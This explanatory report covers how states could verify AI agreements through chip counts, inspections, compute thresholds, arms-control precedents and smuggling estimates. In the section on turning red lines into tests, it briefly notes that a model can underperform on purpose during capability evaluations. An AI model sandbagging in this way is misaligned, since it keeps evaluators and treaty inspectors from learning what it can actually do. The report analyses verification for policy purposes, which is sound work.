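# Verifying How a Rival's AI System Behaves versus Verifying That It Does Not Exist

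## The two things a state might need to check

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement. Governments have verified agreements on missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants for decades, but research on how to verify agreements on artificial intelligence dates mostly from 2023 onwards. A state that fears a rival's AI can ask for two kinds of assurance. One is that the rival's systems behave within agreed limits, for instance by refusing to help anyone build a biological weapon. The other is that the rival has not built a certain kind of system at all. Inspectors would need different evidence for each and could make different kinds of mistakes.

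The verifying state checks whether the inspected state is complying, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with each other. An international body can also do the checking, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites around the world. Either way, verification ends with a finding. The IAEA, for example, reports apparent breaches, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to governments. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, verification not only catches breaches but also deters them, because they might be discovered, and gives a state that complies a way to show it.

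### From chips to a working system

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. A developer starts with random weights and begins a training run, in which a program gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Further training on chosen examples, and on tasks whose results a computer can score, turns this text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out work on its own.

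The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, which their owners install by the thousand in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. A common yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations a second. The total computation, or compute, of a training run is roughly:

chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds

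Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of full speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform about 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can use the same calculation to set an upper limit on the computation used for training there.

A training run produces a file small enough to fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less hardware than training it. A few dozen chips or fewer can run one copy, although a company with millions of users needs many thousands.

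Researchers on verification have therefore concentrated on the chips. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at the American think tank RAND, argue that inspectors can account for chips less intrusively than for any other input to AI. Electricity is harder to track because it has so many other uses, and data and algorithms are harder to track because they take up so little space. Chips also come from few places. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

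Developers continue to change a model after its initial training. They retrain it on small sets of examples, at a fraction of the original cost. They also give it standing instructions, add filters that block certain requests, and connect it to tools such as web search, a programming environment or the controls of a machine. One product may therefore refuse a request that another product with the same weights carries out. A claim about behaviour has to cover the weights, instructions, filters and tools together, as they are on a given date. An inspector cannot determine that behaviour by examining the weights alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques for looking inside models inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party, and notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models.

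### The ordinary tools of verification

Treaties usually begin with declarations. The inspected state reports what it owns and does, and later steps test whether that report is correct and complete. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose that the owners and users of large computing clusters declare both the hardware and how it is used, including weights, training code and data. The declaration of use is much more sensitive, because a rival who obtained the weights would have the model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that equipment trusted by both sides examine this material and reveal little more than a verdict. Locations are easier to share. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

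"National technical means" is the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on them instead of inspectors, and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. A satellite can find a large building with heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment, but it cannot show what the chips inside compute. Human sources and intercepted messages might reveal that. Baker and colleagues list such intelligence as one of the few methods a state may be able to use alone, but warn that third parties will find it hard to confirm. A government that uses secret evidence to accuse a rival may therefore convince only its allies.

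On-site inspections fill some of that gap. In routine inspections, inspectors visit declared sites, on a schedule or by random choice, to count equipment, read records and compare both with the declaration. In a challenge inspection, they visit a place that another party suspects, at short notice and whether or not the inspected state declared it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Refusal can itself count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other parties may presume that a state which will not cooperate has something to hide. For ambiguous signs, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation, to a demand that the inspected state pause the cluster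 in question.

### Three kinds of claim

A behavioural claim is about what a given AI system does or does not do, such as a claim that the chatbots a state's companies offer to the public give no usable help with making nerve agents. An absence claim is that a system, training run or facility of a given kind does not exist, such as a claim that the state has trained no model for breaking into computer networks without human direction. A production limit, which caps the means of making AI, falls between the two. For example, a state might promise to operate no more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, meaning hardware as fast as 200,000 H100 chips.

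One counterexample refutes any of these claims, but confirming them is harder. To confirm the claim about nerve agents, a tester would have to know that none of a practically endless number of requests draws out the forbidden help, and that no later update will change this. To confirm the absence of the hacking model, an inspector would have to know that no place under the state's control holds it. Checking a production limit is easier because the inspector counts chips instead of doing either search. But the count is useful only if the inspector has found all the chips, so every production limit also depends on a claim of absence, that there are no uncounted chips. Even a state that stays under the cap could build the system its rival fears.

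### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verifying state's task into four subgoals. They reworked a framework that the IAEA uses so that, if all four subgoals are met, no large-scale use of AI chips can have broken the rules.

1. Declared computations were what the inspected state said they were. A run that it reported as weather forecasting, for instance, was not the training of an AI model.
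2. Declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires. A state can report honestly and still be in breach, for example by openly declaring a model in the hope that nobody notices a missing approval.
3. The declarations account for all the large-scale work of known data centres, so that no unreported training run took place there.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no undeclared clusters inside known ones. This subgoal also covers large collections of chips scattered over many places.

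Some agreements do not require all four subgoals. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifying state could skip or simplify some of them for a narrower claim, such as a positive statement about how certain chips were used. If the inspected state only wants to show that one named model passed one test, the first two subgoals are enough. A rule that covers all of a state's models requires more.

| Subgoal | Behavioural rule for all of a state's models | Ban on a kind of system or training run | Cap on chips |
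|---|---|---|---|
| Declared computations were as reported | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Declared models have the required properties | Needed | Needed if the ban depends on what a system can do | Not needed |
| Known data centres are fully accounted for | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| No hidden data centres or clusters | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A cap on chips is the easiest to verify, because the inspector only has to count hardware and does not need to know what it computes. A cap on training computation is harder to verify, because the inspector must also know what the chips did and for how long, which involves the first and third subgoals.

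A rule about conduct permits the rival to have the system, but the verifying state must still search for hidden facilities, because testers can examine only the models they are given. A state could submit a well-behaved model for every test and run another in secret, either in a hidden building or during the unrecorded hours of a declared one. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of tests would reveal nothing about a model the verifying state did not know to ask for. Testing a rival's public products over the internet also helps little. Such tests miss everything the rival runs in private, a dishonest operator might recognise them and serve special answers, and they do not show how the model acquired its behaviour.

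Verification is also only as strong as the weakest of the four subgoals. Suppose that inspectors would have a 90%, 90% and 80% chance of catching a breach of the first three, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A state that wants to cheat and knows these odds will hide a data centre, so the chance of catching it is about 20%, and better model tests would not raise that figure. Baker and colleagues state this rule but add that a state might instead combine small violations under several subgoals, each too minor to notice. To guard against this, they propose a margin of safety, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

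Scale also limits what a state can verify, more for rules about behaviour than for bans. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That describes the training of a leading model quite well, but not a single copy of a finished model that has been altered with a little extra training and runs on a few machines. They concede that a frontier model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous. A verifying state that completed all four subgoals at this scale could be fairly confident that its rival had carried out no secret training run of frontier size, but less confident that every copy of every permitted model behaved as required.

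### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not yet agreed to anything that would require such checks. In November 2024 they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both steps in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from its state news agency, Xinhua. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China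 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. The dialogue might come closer to verification in time. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. Comparing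 assessment methods would still fall far short of giving the other side's testers access.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time they made a behavioural commitment. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The difference is large because, if the commitment covers only major actions, an AI system could pick individual targets by itself in an operation that a human had launched.

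Neither government has announced any means of verifying the understanding. AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" without naming one, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump warned at the same Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), which gives little reason to expect inspectors soon. Inspection would be hard in any case, because whether a human takes part in a decision depends on command procedures and software settings, which an armed force can change without altering the model's weights. Baker and colleagues note that small models often suffice for narrow military purposes, so a full account of both countries' large data centres would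 not establish whether either was complying with the understanding.

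## Writing a rule whose breach can be seen

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would be hard to verify however many inspectors the two governments exchanged, because neither has specified what would count as a breach. Negotiators have to settle that before anyone can design an inspection. One way to test a draft rule is to ask what single observation would prove a breach. Under a total ban, finding one forbidden object is enough. Under a numerical cap, the verifying state needs a count above the limit. Under a rule on conduct, it usually needs to see an act and know something about the circumstances, such as who ordered it or what it was for.

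Purpose is especially hard to establish. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, excludes agreements that are solely about intentions, because other states can observe only what a government does. The ban on biological weapons has this difficulty because it permits medical research on the same germs that it forbids as weapons.

### One missile is enough

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) gave each side three years to eliminate its longer-range missiles in this class and 18 months to eliminate the shorter-range ones. It also barred both sides from producing or flight-testing such missiles, and from possessing any after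 those deadlines. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles by May 1991. From then on, finding one such missile in the Soviet Union would have proved a violation, whereas under a cap of 200, inspectors would have had to find 201.

The drafters also ruled out arguments about individual missiles. If one missile of a type had a forbidden range, all missiles of that type counted as forbidden. If a launcher had ever held or fired one, all launchers of its type counted too. A launch canister of the relevant kind counted as a missile unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it held no missile. Such rules are easy to apply because they forbid more than the negotiators fear. Russia later used these rules to criticize the United States, which had tested a new missile beyond 499 km from HIMARS, a truck-mounted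 rocket launcher, in October 2021. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia argued the test would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal under the treaty, which was by then defunct.

The treaty was weaker on cruise missiles, which fly like small unmanned aircraft. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, which the other side's sensors could measure. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out, even if nobody had ever flown it that far. Robert O'Neill, the editor of Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles, warned that neither outside inspection nor test flights reliably reveal such a missile's range or warhead. As an exception, a state could test a cruise missile over any distance from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend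 to base the missile on land, so compliance depended on the state's intention, while the rest of the treaty regulated objects.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a briefing published by his office in the US, describes how Russia used the exception. Russia first flew a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well over 500 km from a fixed launcher. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as lawful by itself. An analyst could see the breach only by showing that both flights involved the same missile, which closely resembled others from the same design bureau.

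Washington raised the matter repeatedly from 2013. Russia denied any violation and, according to Coats, pressed for details that would reveal how the United States had found out. It did not acknowledge the missile until Washington published its designation in late 2017, and then insisted that its range was legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) quotes the US position that every missile of that type was illegal, as was every launcher of the type that fired it. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. When Russia held a public briefing on the missile in January 2019, a US spokeswoman replied, according to TASS, that nothing Russia could show would change the fact that it had already tested the missile beyond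 500 km. The United States left the treaty that year.

Better evidence may have emerged in 2025. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), Ukrainian officials say Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and a military source says one flew more than 1,200 km. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) adds that debris from that flight was marked 9M729. The dispute had lacked both a marked missile and a measured flight. But this evidence comes from a country at war with Russia, six years after the treaty ended, and Russia could have extended the missile's range in the meantime. The treaty's limit of zero prevented arguments about how many missiles were too many, but the parties still had to agree on whether a particular missile was banned.

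### Making permitted and forbidden aircraft look different

SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each side had to count the other's forces with satellites and other national technical means, and some aircraft were hard to classify from above. For example, 31 Soviet refuelling tankers were Myasishchev aircraft of the same type as one of the country's heavy bombers.

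The negotiators solved this by requiring "functionally related observable differences". The Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty (1979) defines these as visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. Removing the bomb bay would count, but painting a stripe would not, because a striped aircraft can still drop bombs. The Soviet Union agreed to give all 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The standard was partly a bargain, however. For existing types of bomber, the treaty accepted differences in appearance alone to separate aircraft equipped with long-range cruise missiles or air-to-surface ballistic missiles from those without them. It also entirely exempted the Tu-142, a submarine-hunting relative of the Tu-95 bomber.

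AI chips present the same difficulty as the tankers, since a chip that trains a forbidden model looks like one that answers customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a wiring scheme that would amount to a functionally related difference. The owner would wire chips together in groups of perhaps 128 and connect each group to the outside by a link fast enough to carry text but too slow for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. An inspector could check the wiring without seeing any code. The difference would remain functional only until developers learned to train well over slow links, which researchers are working on.

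### Why nobody can certify that a file is gone

If a treaty forbade a state to possess a particular AI model, the forbidden object would be a file of weights. When the Soviet Union destroyed a missile in front of American inspectors, it had one missile fewer and would have needed a factory to replace it. A state that deleted a model in front of inspectors would show only that this copy was gone. Another could be on a drive in a desk, where no satellite or radiation detector would find it. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. Although a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one.

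A claim that no copies of a model exist is more believable if inspectors have watched its weights file since it was made. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of the building. These measures cannot help with models already in circulation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Their draft treaty therefore lets people keep using these models and forbids only large-scale further training of them. For new models, Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied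 the result.

Machines are easier to ban than files because nobody can copy a cluster of chips with a keystroke. The number of chips is also finite, so the more of a state's computing power inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be, as Harack and colleagues observe. Drafters can therefore replace the claim that a model does not exist with the claim that the state has no unmonitored machines able to produce it.

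This substitution works much less well for running a model than for training one. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights is too large for that at two bytes per weight, but it fits when compressed to one byte per weight, as developers often do. A state that already had the model's weights could run it on a cluster that the draft permits. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments would need far more invasive controls on inference, and they argue for stopping before anyone trains one.

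### Thresholds in current proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, shows how a rule against a feared system can rest on a numerical limit. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely observe. So the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. As with the INF Treaty's canisters, the inspected state cannot excuse a breach by claiming innocent intentions. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they limit computation because it is easier to measure and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

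*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four name thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The third column below shows how far each ban's threshold would have to fall in three years to keep out equally capable models, if the computation needed for a given ability kept shrinking threefold a year.

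| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Equivalent ban after three years | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Cluster banned above | Cluster monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 4 × 10^22 | 10^22 | No limit given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
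| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^19 operations a second (10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^17 (100 H100-equivalents) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^20 operations a second (100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^18 (1,000 H100-equivalents) |

The strictest ban on training sets a compute limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. A run on ten thousand H100s for 90 days, about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be illegal under the two lower limits but would only need a licence under the two higher ones. The gap reflects a lack of knowledge as well as different attitudes to risk. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set their limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

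Limits on clusters produce clearer evidence than limits on training, because checking a training limit requires a record of what the chips did. To prove a breach of the 16-chip rule, an inspector only needs to find three standard servers, with eight H100s each, in one undeclared building. The state may own millions of chips, but the rule comes close to banning them at any address it has not declared. The draft also covers chips in different places if fast connections link them, so a state cannot evade the limit by spreading one cluster over several buildings.

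The cluster limit also has to fit the training limit. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough to make secretly training a new model unattractive. They would reach 10^23, the limit on further training of an existing model, in about ten weeks, or in six months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The cluster limit is therefore a weaker safeguard against altering an old model than against building a new one. Drafters must also decide whether successive rounds of further training add up. If they do not, ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would be legal.

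### Why the thresholds drift

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and their draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10^22. The 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

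Better hardware also extends a computation threshold from a few large companies to many more actors. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the same amount of computation fits into ever smaller facilities, and that methods of training over slow connections may make it possible to use consumer hardware.

An AI system can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they give better answers when their operator lets them compute for longer. Daley considers it defensible to monitor large training runs for now, because they need so many chips and so much power, but warns that extra computation at the answering stage can add new abilities without a new run. A rule that counts only training operations would miss these gains.

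Scher and colleagues offer several remedies. In an emergency, the head of a joint technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. This is a weak point because efficiency gains always call for tighter limits, and a government that benefits from a loose limit could let the tighter one lapse by withholding its consent. Their draft would also restrict research into better training methods. A breach of that restriction may involve only an idea and some experiments on a few chips, so they rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect it. A supporting rule would allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. This produces better evidence because an unlisted technique in the training code is itself a breach.

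The draft also lets supervised work in areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars exceed the ban's limits. The INF Treaty's exception for test launchers is a reason for caution here. Inspectors would have to know that a large medical model was not also a general one, and they could not learn that from the project's label.

Daley considers a more modest rule, under which each side could train models of any size but would have to declare training runs above a threshold in advance and accept monitoring. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach whatever the resulting model could do. A badly chosen threshold would also do less harm, since a state that crossed it would owe the other side notice and access instead of having to stop. The two sides would still have to agree on how large an undeclared run monitoring must be able to detect, and how quickly. Daley expects opponents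 of any agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

### Turning a red line into a test

Rules on behaviour usually begin as statements that everyone can endorse. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and that no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. A model could cross the cyberattack line without attacking anyone, because the line covers what a system is able to do. The line on power covers what a system does, but deciding whether an increase is undue requires judgement.

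Before anyone could test a rival's model against the line on cyberattacks, the two governments would have to agree on at least the following:

- The system under test, with its instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights.
- The tester's freedom to rephrase requests, remove filters or train the model further.
- The amount of human help that is compatible with acting "by itself".
- The tasks that stand in for real attacks, and the loss that counts as serious.
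- The time, computation and number of attempts allowed, and the score that counts as a breach.

A rule might allow a model to complete no more than 10 of 100 agreed break-in tasks on an isolated network. A score of 11 would prove a breach only if the rule also fixed the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success at each attempt would complete about two of the 100 tasks if it had one attempt at each, and would pass. With fifty attempts at each, its chance of completing a given task would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and it would almost certainly fail. A passing score would still leave doubts, because a model can underperform on purpose, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluations too young to establish many important properties.

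A rule can also require the model to behave in a certain way. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments might have AI systems built to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but might be very hard for more capable ones. The obvious proof of a breach would be a record of a model giving the forbidden help. The inspected state could reply that the record was forged or came from another model, so the rule would need an agreed way to authenticate it.

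A limit of zero also works differently for AI behavior than it did for missiles, because no country builds an intermediate-range missile by accident, but every AI model makes mistakes. If a model gave forbidden help once in a million requests and received ten million a day, it would break an absolute rule ten times a day, and an honest state would look the same as a careless one. The drafters could set a maximum failure rate, though it would take many observations to establish the actual rate. They could also require states to report and correct failures, and the evidence of a breach would then be a known failure that the state had not reported.

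Duties of this kind are often the easiest way to make a rule on conduct checkable. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. A run without both approvals is a breach, whatever the model later does. The signatures show that inspectors looked, but the model may still turn out to be dangerous. The check also requires the training to take place in a building that inspectors can enter. Harack and colleagues judge that five years of serious effort could make rules on data centre computations verifiable, but rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree.

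## Checking that no hidden AI capacity exists

Inspectors can approve or refuse a training run only at a site they know about. To check for hidden sites, a state can count the chips that leave factories and compare the total with the number in declared data centres. It can also search the rival's territory for sites that might house undeclared chips. The count shows how much computing power could be hidden in total, at most, and the search shows how large any single hidden site is likely to be, at most. Neither can rule out hidden chips entirely, so the state also has to work out what any chips it missed could do, and how much a search that finds nothing should reassure it.

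### Counting chips from the factory onwards

A chip count is a stock balance of the kind that a warehouse keeps:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed or worn out − chips located

Inspectors could count new chips quite precisely because, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, so few companies make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses those machines to make nearly all advanced chips, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins the chips to their memory. Only three firms make that high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Inspectors at these plants could record each new chip and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping until a technician installs it in a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory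 for frontier chips infeasible today because such plants are large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production.

Memory use is another check on reported chip production, because each type of AI chip needs a known amount of memory. A manufacturer that made more chips than it reported would use more memory than its reported output explains. Outsiders can already attempt a rough version of this check. For example, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use.

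The Chinese company Huawei is the main exception, because it cannot use the densest manufacturing processes and relies partly on Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's AI computing power in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Omitting Huawei's chips would leave a small gap in a worldwide count but a larger one in a count of China's chips, and inspectors could include them only by working inside Chinese plants.

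Chips sold before the accounting starts are harder to count than new ones, since no inspector logged them. The inspected state would have to declare them, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors could then confirm the locations and owners of many of them. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips and reported that Epoch AI had already traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, but they do not show how they reached that figure.

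Their "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, because the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in that unit. The number of physical chips is smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. An inspector who counted physical chips and compared the result with a total in H100-equivalents would wrongly conclude that millions of chips were missing.

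Public information is also better on who owns AI chips than on where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold about 15% of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. For most of the other 17 million, researchers can identify the company from public sources but not the building. Chips in China are especially hard to locate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the clusters verified there as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country reveals little about its infrastructure. Declarations would supply many of the missing addresses, but inspectors would still need a reliable total to compare the declarations with.

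### How wrong the total could be

Epoch AI derives its totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The figures cover only the five largest designers of AI chips and make no explicit allowance for retired chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group found it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is as large as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten suspect is unaccounted for.

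Even a perfect sales record would not show how many chips are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were operating only 12 to 16 million, since installation can take months. Inspectors would also have to count the remaining 4 to 8 million, which were in transit or awaiting installation, because otherwise the inspected state could claim that any missing chips were still on their way.

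The stock also grows quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of 20 million keeps that pace, it will exceed 50 million by the end of 2026, and a 5% error would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents from the count alone, a verifying state would need a worldwide total accurate to about 0.02%.

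Checking for hidden AI capacity is easier in one country than worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or a little more than a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1% of that total.

### Smuggling as a trial of chip accounting

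Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have tried to evade the restrictions. Their success gives some idea of how well ordinary commercial records would track chips that a determined state wanted to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in China.

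The estimate combines two lines of evidence. One starts with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, and scales that number up to account for undetected smuggling. The total is 350,000 if investigators catch 80% of smuggled chips and 2.8 million if they catch 10%, before any discount for false allegations and shipments that never arrived. Epoch AI chose a central value of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounts, this line of evidence gives a median of about 530,000.

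The other estimate starts from the black market in China and multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, giving a median of about 700,000. Much of it builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. It is somewhat reassuring that the two medians agree, but the ranges are wide, and both estimates rely on what journalists happened to find.

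Customs records offer a third check, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though it does not show which servers contained AI chips or where they went.

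Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, shows how the stock balance works for a single company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued servers containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The shortfall of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

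Inspectors can detect a shortage like this by checking a random sample of chips. If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing and an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. In the largest American smuggling case, involving $2.5 billion of Super Micro Computer servers, the accused allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Inspectors would therefore have to test the sampled chips instead of just reading their labels.

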